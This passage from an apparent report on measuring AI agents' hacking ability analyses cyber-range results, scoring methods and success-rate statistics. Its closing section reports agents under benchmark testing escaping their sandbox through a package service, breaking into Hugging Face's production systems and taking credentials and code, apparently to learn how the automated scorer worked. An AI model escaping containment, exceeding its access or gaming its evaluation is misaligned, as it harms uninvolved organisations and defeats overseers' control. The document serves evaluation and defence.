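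Balassone and colleagues blur this distinction in their conclusion, where they contrast the 55% to 80% with 4% to 8% for the other network. The 4% to 8% is coverage, which ranged from 4% to 34% across all the runs.

The paper's conclusions also conflict. The abstract presents the agents as plausibly mistakable for the real groups, but according to the discussion, their activity patterns "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles" and the imitation is too generic. The evidence fits the discussion better, because all five versions began with the same techniques and differed only late in the attack. The agents also used no custom malware, encrypted control channels or methods for hiding their tracks, although several of the real groups are known for these. It would help to score each run against the other four groups' profiles too. If an agent imitating one group matched another's profile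 equally well, the precision figure would be little evidence of successful imitation.

Fidelity can also conflict with success. In 8 of the 10 runs on the company network, the agents took over the defender's own management software, often using default passwords. This was among their most effective moves, but it made them less faithful imitations because no profile called for it.

Balassone and colleagues count a run as a compromise, and so a win for the attacker, if the agent gains control of the domain or takes at least three machines through lateral movement. One agent on the company network took only two machines and got no further than the firewalls, yet its run counts as a compromise. An agent on the other network also took two machines, but its run counts as defended. Reporting that attackers won all ten runs on the company network and none on the other therefore slightly overstates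 the difference between the networks, though it is still large.

### A range with two organizations

The attackers did badly on the network with two organizations, a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own Active Directory forest and firewalls. Although the two share a monitoring system, they are closer to real separate organizations than anything in MHBench or the Canadian study.

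The ten defended runs don't show whether agents can move between organizations, because the agents failed to get into a first one. In nine of the runs, the agent didn't take control of any machine in either organization. In the other, it took over a gateway after the defender's session had already ended. One agent found valid credentials, but a firewall kept it from using them.

Two of the imitated groups, APT28 and Sandworm Team, are among those that ATT&CK records as having used one victim to get into another, so a faithful imitation might have included such a move.

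An earlier experiment in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* got further on the same network. With no defender present, Claude Opus 4.6 took control of both forests after about 48 hours of work over several sessions. In the best early session, which lasted more than 11 hours, it captured the healthcare provider but not the government agency. It broke through when it recovered an administrator's password shared by several systems, which gave it access to six machines it had been unable to enter.

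If that password came from one organization and opened machines in the other, the agent used a stolen credential to move between them. But the researchers attribute the long duration to the need for an independent chain of exploits in each forest. That sounds more like two separate break-ins, in which case compromising the healthcare provider may have done little to help the agent get into the government agency.

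## Cyber ranges that test whole attacks

The range with the healthcare provider and the government agency is unusual in containing two organizations. The best-known results of 2026 come from three ranges that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. AI agents have now completed all three. This is good evidence that an agent can carry out a long attack from start to finish without human help, but much weaker evidence that it could then move into another organization's network.

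### How a run works

Before a run, the evaluator sets the agent's starting point, goal and budget, and decides what earns credit. These choices all affect the score, so two results for the same model can differ considerably and both be correct.

On Zero Energy, the agent starts with control of one machine that can reach the company's network, but it has no login there. The machine typically runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. An evaluator could instead start the agent with an ordinary employee's account, which would skip the break-in and test only what comes afterward.

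On The Last Ones, the agent has to copy sensitive data out of a protected database inside a company, a goal that the evaluator can check. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, reports a budget of up to 100 million text tokens for each of five separate runs. It also describes a fairly plain scaffold, in which the model reasons, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. The scaffold has no layer like Incalmo to choose routes or search machines for passwords, so the score depends more on the model.

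A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack produces far more than that. The scaffold therefore compacts the earlier part of the record during the run. This probably matters especially for credentials, because a password that the agent finds in the first hour may be useless until the ninth. By then, the agent has the password only if it is still in the compacted record or the agent saved it somewhere else.

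A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of budget, or occasionally when the evaluator's equipment fails. Some ranges give partial credit. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps in nine groups, so AISI can report how far each agent got. Other results count only runs that reached the goal.

A cyber range tests movement between organizations only if the agent starts with access to one organization and has to reach a goal in another. None of AISI's three ranges is set up this way.

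### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is the 32-step corporate network attack on which several models discussed earlier got stuck. Its steps, which include stealing credentials, moving laterally, reconnaissance and reverse engineering, all take place inside one company. AISI describes that company's network as small and weakly defended.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the first results, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

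The researchers found that performance rose log-linearly with the budget, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, a tenfold increase added 59% to 9.8 steps, or about six steps. The resulting 15.6 fits the average of 16 that Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports for the same model. At that rate, doubling the budget would add a little under two steps.

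The researchers saw no sign of the gains leveling off by 100 million tokens. But if Opus 4.6 had kept improving at that rate, it would have needed tens of billions of tokens to complete all 32 steps on average. A better model arrived two months later and improved the results with far fewer tokens than that.

A low score is less reassuring when the token budget is small, because an agent that fails to move from one organization to another might succeed with a larger budget. The researchers point out that using more tokens takes no technical skill, so the score at 10 million tokens reflects what an attacker could do on a small budget and is little guide to what a patient one could do.

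The best of these early runs completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimates that those steps would take a human expert about 6 hours, out of roughly 14 for the whole attack. (Blockport gives 20 hours for the whole attack. The 14 comes from AISI's own paper, but it is an estimate too, and neither number should be treated as a human baseline.)

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. The newest models in the paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past three.

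The models may have failed for reasons other than a poor understanding of industrial equipment. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed the same range in April 2026, CyberScoop reported that it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the attack, before reaching the industrial part. Its failure therefore showed almost nothing about its skill with industrial systems.

A range with a second organization at the end of the chain would have the same problem. An agent that never gets out of the first organization scores zero on the second, even if it could have recognized and used the right credential. The agents that attacked the healthcare provider and the government agency under AI defense mostly failed in this way.

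### The first completions and the differing figures

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 followed. The published success rates for both models differ from one report to the next:

| Model and report | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | not completed |
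| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not completed |

Mythos Preview's score rose from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 because AISI tested a newer checkpoint in May, a version of the model saved after further training. Both scores are correct, but they describe different versions under one name. AISI rightly concludes that a jump in ability doesn't always come with a new product. The best estimate for the later version comes from the May figures alone, since pooling them with April's would mix the two versions.

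The reason GPT-5.5's result changed is less clear. The 3 of 10 figure is the better one to use because it comes from AISI itself, while the 2 of 10 comes from gentic.news, a secondary source. The difference is a single run and would hardly matter even if both figures were exact.

The April average is more informative than the April success rate. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, according to Blockport. If that average covers the same ten runs, the three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 steps, and the seven failures averaged about 18. That is only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually got. Mythos Preview apparently still got stuck at a similar point on most attempts, but it sometimes got past that point and finished.

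AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody had gained access to the network. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, after the May results, AISI said the evidence did not show how the models would perform against defended enterprise systems.

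### What a planted path does to a score

In its earlier ranges, AISI deliberately left a weak route to the goal. Planting a route is useful because designers then know that the range has a solution, can list the steps in order, and can tell that two agents that stop at step 12 have met the same obstacle.

But a planted path is also guaranteed to work. The designers put each credential where an agent could find it and made sure it opened something useful. On a real network, an intruder finds plenty of passwords that are out of date or open nothing of interest, and has to decide which ones are worth pursuing. An agent that follows a planted path from one machine to the next has shown that it can find a working route, which is a real skill, but it hasn't had to deal with most of the dead ends it would meet on a real network.

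This would be a bigger problem in a range with two organizations. If the designers leave a working credential for organization B on a server in organization A, they have already decided that a connection exists, that nobody has revoked the credential, and that B accepts it from wherever the agent is. At Okta, refusing the credential from the Salesloft intruder's location was enough to stop the intruder.

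Removing the planted path also has drawbacks. Without a known route, the designers can't write an ordered list of steps in advance, so they lose the easiest way to give partial credit. And if every agent fails, they can't tell from the scores whether the agents are too weak or there is no way in.

### Zero Energy

AISI accepted that risk with Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the range as a test of whether models can discover and exploit an attack path in a company network with no intentionally planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

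The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. The network has separate Active Directory forests for corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for the highest-privilege administrative work, and endpoint protection.

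The agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. They got no plan or hints about the route. To prove they had succeeded, they had to recover the scrambled form of the main domain administrator's password.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
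| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no solves | no solves |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would make the result 11 of 12, so excluding it makes little difference.

Many headlines used the fastest run instead of the median. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect, and its $168 cost is not prohibitive either. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million text tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed for a single run on the much easier Last Ones.

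Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) corrects another popular comparison, between the five months people took to build the network and the five hours a model took to break into it. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy, so we can't say how much faster the models were than people.

AISI says both successful models did original security research during their runs, which it had not seen before in its ranges. This makes it less likely that they were repeating a memorized solution. It also supports OpenAI's assessment that the two models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. One criterion for that level is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

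The improvement since The Last Ones is large, although AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed on every attempt. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so these failures don't establish that it lacks the ability.

### Where the setup helped the models

Zero Energy has several limitations, and AISI describes them openly. They don't all matter equally for the claim about movement between organizations.

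The most important caveat is that a misconfigured router gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. They could reach protected services, including the servers that check logins, without first compromising the outward-facing machines. They still had no credentials, but AISI considers them to have effectively started with a foothold. The runs therefore show less than AISI had planned about breaking in from outside, and more about what a model can do once it is partly in.

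The success count doesn't show that an agent which took over the research forest went through the corporate and management forests first, because the agents had network access to internal systems from the start. Even a confirmed move between forests would have stayed inside one fictional company, and whether forests can stand in for organizations is a separate question.

Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to split the test in its next version, so that in some runs the agent has to break in and in others it starts with a foothold. That should show how much of the difficulty comes from breaking in and how much from moving around afterward.

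Zero Energy's goal is a further limitation, because an agent won once it recovered the administrator's password in scrambled form and did not have to find a use for it elsewhere. A move into another organization would begin at about that point, when the agent has a powerful credential and must work out whether anyone else's systems would accept it.

AISI also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine, because it didn't work well on the simulated hardware. This matters when assessing credential theft because the feature is designed to prevent such theft. It is unknown whether it would have stopped either model. The Windows systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward, which is realistic for many companies but not for the most careful ones.

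The Zero Energy network also had no cloud systems, cloud identity providers or real users, and AISI acknowledges that a company without any cloud services is unusual today. The Salesloft intruder reached hundreds of companies through access tokens for cloud services. No agent, however capable, could have attempted anything similar on this network. Internet access was off throughout, so the agent couldn't reach any outside organization.

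Leaving out parts of a real network can make a range harder as well as easier. A larger network with careless users and forgotten servers offers an intruder more ways in, though it also takes longer to search. Thesis9 makes this point about size, and it probably applies to suppliers too, since each connection to another company gives the intruder more to understand but also another possible route out of the network.

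AISI tested all three models without the cyber safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking, so it warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and with extra vetting for people who want broader access. Testing without safeguards seems right for measuring what an agent can do, since a refusal would hide the ability, but it overstates what a criminal with an ordinary account could do to the extent that the safeguards work.

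AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent might each produce better results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. The NCSC does think it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that fall short of its recommended standards.

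These positions are compatible. The 23 successful runs are very strong evidence that the models can find an unplanned route through a reasonably secure company, at least from a generous starting position. But all 23 were against one network, Zero Energy, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many companies the models could compromise.

### Tests by other evaluators

Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra give some idea of how far the success on Zero Energy extends. The model averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. Irregular designed the benchmark to test whether a model can carry out a full attack, including planning, adapting and recovering when an intermediate step fails. None of those abilities requires a second organization, so a high score would not show whether a model can move between organizations.

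GPT-6 Astra outperformed Sol on both CyScenarioBench and Zero Energy, but by very different margins. It did about twice as well on CyScenarioBench, while on Zero Energy it succeeded every time and Sol never did. A single target tends to exaggerate differences, because a model just below the required ability fails every time and a model just above it may rarely fail. CyScenarioBench's average over ten scenarios is likely to be a better guide to how the two would compare on an unfamiliar network.

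Irregular also has a suite called FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, and it solved none in the top category, Elite. The tasks differ from attacking a whole network, but they show that a model can solve Zero Energy in every completed run and still fail most medium and hard challenges against real products.

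The consultancy Booz Allen tested models in a live Active Directory environment. It measured how far each model got through the stages of an attack, and based the score on network traffic and computer logs instead of the model's own report. This is a good rule because agents sometimes carry on as if they had found a credential when they hadn't, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the Canadian study, and a score based on their reports would include those mistakes.

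*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos, out of 18 models, finished the attack, and that a cheap harness (also called a scaffold) then closed the gap. Incalmo had much the same effect on MHBench. This suggests that a ranking of models by range results can become outdated as soon as somebody writes better software around the weaker ones.

### What changes when somebody defends the network

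None of AISI's three ranges had a person or an AI system responding to the attack. Zero Energy came closest because its endpoint protection could act automatically, but nobody investigated what it found. AISI accepts that the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. The NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders respond in time.

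There is some reason to think defenders would make a difference. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run but scored only 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, so it is much weaker at staying hidden than at breaking in. Its median run also took 42.6 hours, which would give a security team nearly two days to notice the attack.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* offers the most direct evidence, because it compares the same networks with and without AI defenders. Full control of the machines let the defenders stop the attacker completely on both MHBench networks, though doing so meant losing every server in the larger one.

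The network with the healthcare provider and the government agency allows a rougher comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 eventually took over both organizations when nobody was defending them, but agents built on the same model made almost no progress against AI defenders. The agents that faced defenders also had to imitate particular hacking groups, which may explain part of the difference.

Defenders' tools can also help an attacker, as when the agents imitating hacking groups took over the defender's own management software. Security tools need powerful accounts to work, which makes them valuable to an intruder. A range without defenders removes this opportunity, so it doesn't necessarily make every part of an attack easier.

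When a range has two organizations, the difficulty of moving between them also depends on whether they share a defender. The healthcare provider and the government agency share a monitoring system, so an alarm in one can alert whoever is watching the other. Salesloft's customers had no shared monitoring system, and Cloudflare didn't know about its intruder for eleven days. In that respect, moving between the simulated organizations is probably harder than moving between the real ones was.

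RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators include active defenders. RAND's results suggest that capture-the-flag tasks may be nearing saturation, and it cites AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview as a sign that ranges of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be saturated too. Zero Energy largely supports this, since that passive range did not remain a challenge even though it had no planted path.

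RAND's researchers also saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made against the same target. A company that only partly repairs the damage from a break-in may therefore make the next one easier. On a range, the evaluator has to restore every machine between runs. Otherwise an agent could reach the second organization using access that an earlier agent had left behind, and the evaluator would need very good logs to tell the difference.

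## What success rates and step counts can show

The best early run on The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that those steps would take an expert 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32, or only about 43% of the time.

Both percentages are correct, and they differ because the later steps take longer. An expert needs about 16 minutes on average for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten. The designers chose how to divide the attack into steps, and another team might have divided it into 20 or 50.

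The 43% is also uncertain. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the whole attack would take 20 hours, six more than before, but gave no new figure for the first 22 steps. If the extra six hours all belong to the last ten steps, the run did 30% of the work. If they all belong to the first 22, it did 60%. If the estimate rose by the same proportion for every step, the share is still 43%.

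Expert hours describe reasonably well how much human labor an agent could replace. They are less useful for judging how close the agent came to finishing the task, because an agent that stops after step 22 might lack one minor skill or many major ones.

### Multiplying the steps

An agent completes a chain only if it completes every step, so its chance of success is a product:

P(whole chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

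Here p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second given that the agent has completed the first, and so on up to the last step, k. With a 95% chance at each of 32 steps, an agent would finish about 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 99% chance at each step, it would finish about 72% of the time.

When two steps need the same credential, the second step's success rate should be measured only in runs where the agent has completed the first. Suppose an agent saves a password in half its runs, and two later steps succeed only in those runs. Each step has a 50% success rate, and multiplying the two rates gives 25%. But both steps succeed in the same runs, so the agent actually completes both 50% of the time.

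Real agents are more likely to fail at some steps in the chain than at others. Claude Mythos Preview completed the chain in 3 of 10 attempts in April. An agent with the same chance of success at every step would need about 96% per step to match that, and its failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's failed runs averaged about 18 steps, so a single per-step rate would not show where it got stuck.

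### Retries and other routes

The simple product also assumes one attempt at each step, but an agent can usually try again. If the agent with a 95% chance per step gets one retry at each, and the retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, its chance per step rises to 99.75%. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps then rises from 19% to 92%.

That is probably too generous, since an agent often fails the second time for the same reason as the first. It also assumes that a failure doesn't set the agent back. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this matters for a chain of k milestones, with a small chance p of success at each attempt and a budget of B attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about Bpᵏ. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, where k! means k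 × (k − 1) × … × 1. With four milestones and 100 attempts, keeping progress makes success tens of thousands of times more likely, though it may still be unlikely.

A record of failures is less reassuring if the agent keeps its progress after each one. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the chain might exceed 1%. The number is at least 169 if each failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

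A range without defenders is close to the second case, because a failed login only uses up some of the agent's text tokens. Defenders who revoke passwords and rebuild machines move an attack closer to the first case. An attack across two organizations is a mix of both, because an intruder thrown out of the second organization may still have access to the first and can try again from there.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route, though intruders often can. Two independent routes, each with a 19% chance of working, give a 35% chance that at least one works. In the Canadian study, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to get the administrator's credentials but still reached the protected file. Multiplying the chances along the planned route would have given that run a zero chance of success.

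### What ten or twelve runs can establish

Even a direct count of completed attacks leaves a lot of uncertainty when there are only ten of them. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true success rates that fit the result, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The most familiar method extends the interval about two standard errors on either side of the observed rate. For 12 successes in 12 runs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

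*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticizes this method for small samples and recommends Wilson intervals, which avoid the problem, or Bayesian ones. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the familiar method when samples are large.) *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results, after comparing several methods on small samples. These are the Wilson intervals for some of the results on AISI's ranges:

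| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones: 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, April: 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, May: 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy: 11 of 11 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |

Mythos Preview's success rate doubled between April and May, but the two intervals overlap considerably. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one had not.

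The success rates on Zero Energy are no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra, because both succeeded in every completed run. The differences in median time and cost are much more informative.

More runs would narrow these intervals. For an agent that never fails, the lower end of the Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), where n is the number of runs, so raising the lower end to 95% would take 73 straight successes. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, that would cost about $12,000, which is not much for a government institute. But few people need a very precise estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy.

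### One network many times

Repeated runs on one network are a poor way to estimate how an agent would do on other networks, which is what people want to know. For example, an agent might always be able to break into half of all companies and never into the other half. If the evaluator happens to build a network like those in the first half, the agent will succeed in 12 runs out of 12. The resulting interval for its success rate, 76% to 100%, will be correct for that network but far too high for companies in general, where the rate is 50%.

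Some evidence suggests that AI agents behave a bit like this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed repeated runs of AI models on software tasks from METR, a research nonprofit. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, they found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent.

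Each extra run on the same network adds less information than the one before. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, if runs on the same network have a correlation of r, then n of them give about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) runs on separate networks. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand runs on one network, let alone twelve, give less information than two runs on separate networks. Nobody has published the correlation for cyber ranges, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

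Zhao also warns that runs launched together may have similar results because they share infrastructure. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy, which gave the models extra access, is a clear example of a shared condition. Repeating the attack cannot average out that advantage, because it is part of the network.

If we count networks instead of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy is one success out of one. The Wilson interval is 21% to 100%, and even that assumes the network was chosen at random from the ones we care about. AISI designed the network, with expert reviewers, to be hard. This is a reason to expect the model to do well on easier networks, but it is based on the design and has little to do with the number 12. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so success varies with the target.

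Showing that an agent can move between organizations in general also requires testing it on different pairs of organizations, because pairs differ in how they are connected, what credentials they share and how closely they monitor each other. Twelve successful crossings between the same two simulated companies would mostly be evidence about that one connection.

### Time horizons

A time horizon avoids relying on a single network by combining results from many tasks. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It fits a curve to a model's results, with success less likely on tasks that take human experts longer:

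log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the results. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, not the time the AI takes. METR found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, so the choice of 50% greatly affects the number.

AISI applies this method to its narrow cyber tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with each task limited to 2.5 million text tokens. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At the older rate the horizon grows a little under threefold a year, and at the newer rate nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

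A separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, found a similar trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study estimated these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The study put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at roughly three hours.

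AISI warns that its trend is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that no one benchmark result is a precise measure of capability. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest tasks have few human timings. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend before Mythos Preview doesn't depend on a single model. It is still unclear whether the two newer models began a faster trend or were a one-time jump.

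Equal multiples of task length may not reflect equal improvements in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that, among METR's software tasks, those that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take about 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. We don't know whether cyber tasks have a similar flat stretch. If they do, some of the early doublings in task length required little improvement in ability.

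Using a time horizon to predict success on a whole attack is also risky. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, suggested that an agent might face a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work, like the chain with the same chance at every step. An agent with a three-hour horizon would then succeed on 50% of three-hour tasks, 25% of six-hour tasks, and about 4% of 14-hour tasks, 14 hours being the lower estimate for The Last Ones. METR's curve, with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, gives the same agent about a 21% chance at 14 hours.

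Opus 4.6 completed The Last Ones in none of its ten attempts, and both predictions fit that result. (The comparison is rough anyway, because Lyptus allowed two million text tokens and AISI up to 100 million.)

Ord has since changed position and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that a time-horizon curve can't establish this either. Suppose some tasks suit an agent and others don't, and the risk of failure is constant within each task. As tasks get longer, the agent soon stops completing the unsuitable ones, so most of its remaining successes come from the suitable ones. The overall curve then flattens, as it would if the risk fell during each task.

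AISI estimated its cyber time horizons from self-contained tasks rather than its ranges, because it had only two ranges at the time. A longer horizon on these tasks is therefore at best indirect evidence that an agent could carry an attack from one organization into another.

### Scoring by outcome, milestone, cost and detection

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as doing well, and the decision can change a comparison. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models on narrow tasks and seven months behind on ranges. The main ways of scoring an attack favor different agents:

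| Scoring rule | What earns a good score | What the score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Reaching the goal by any route | How the agent got there, and how close a failed run came |
| Milestone | Getting far along the expected route | Whether the agent can finish, and its skill at unexpected routes |
| Cost | Succeeding with little money, time or computing | Failed runs, preparation, and what a bigger budget would achieve |
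| Detection | Setting off few alarms | Whether the agent achieved anything |

Outcome scoring measures what victims care about, and an agent can't improve its score by dividing its work into smaller tasks. But the evaluator must still decide how to combine repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) distinguishes pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, which requires all of them to succeed. Incalmo's 37 of 40 networks was a pass@5 result, and its pass^5 result was 28. Pass@k suits an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but the success rate for single runs matters more if one mistake will lock the attacker out.

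Milestones are most useful while agents are too weak to finish the task, since outcome scoring would give them all zero. They become misleading when evaluators combine them into a single number. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) scores how many of seven attack stages a model completes, with and without starting credentials, and averages the result with a score for finding software flaws. A model that is excellent at one and very poor at the other could get the same overall score as a model that is mediocre at both.

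The flaw-finding score has a similar problem. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, while nine frontier models all scored zero on a real one in a large software library. An average of the two tests would describe neither very well. For movement between organizations, the more serious limitation is that Booz Allen's last stage is control of one Windows domain, so an agent that went on to enter another company would score no higher.

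Cost matters because a working attack becomes a widespread threat only if many people can afford it. The usual figure is the cost of a successful run, which leaves out the money spent on failed runs. If a run costs $85 and succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs about $283 on average, more than with an agent that costs $200 per run and always succeeds. Zero Energy's median costs for GPT-6.2 Astra don't have this problem, because it had no failed runs.

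Success on a small token budget may also be weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a larger one. AISI, working with Irregular, found that recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before.

Detection is the hardest of these to score well, and a low number of alarms can mean that the agent failed early. In *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulation for training and testing automated defenders, one simple attacker tried to exploit services without first finding out which ones were running. It never compromised anything, and the network looked deceptively quiet. The simulation therefore also reports how many machines the attacker compromised, how much data it took and how long the defenders needed to contain it. It measures whether services stayed up as well, so that a defender can't get a good score by switching everything off.

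A single detection score may not be enough when an attack spans two organizations, because the same total could come from alarms in either one. An agent that set off dozens of alarms in the first company and none in the second might lose its original foothold but keep the new one. If all the alarms were in the second company, that company might remove the agent within minutes.

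## Evidence from real intrusions and testing incidents

In July 2026, AI agents under test got into the systems of real organizations that had no part in the tests and had not given the permission a human red team would have needed. These incidents, along with cases in which attackers deliberately used AI, are the main evidence of what agents can do on networks that were not built for testing them. The most important details here are where the agent's access came from, whose systems that access opened, and whether a person was directing the attack.

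### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for companies and researchers, announced in mid-July that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know who was running the agents or which model they used.

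OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never intended to release. It was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they broke out through an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

OpenAI reports that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. They ran code on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one server, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several groups of servers.

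The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI first said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked.

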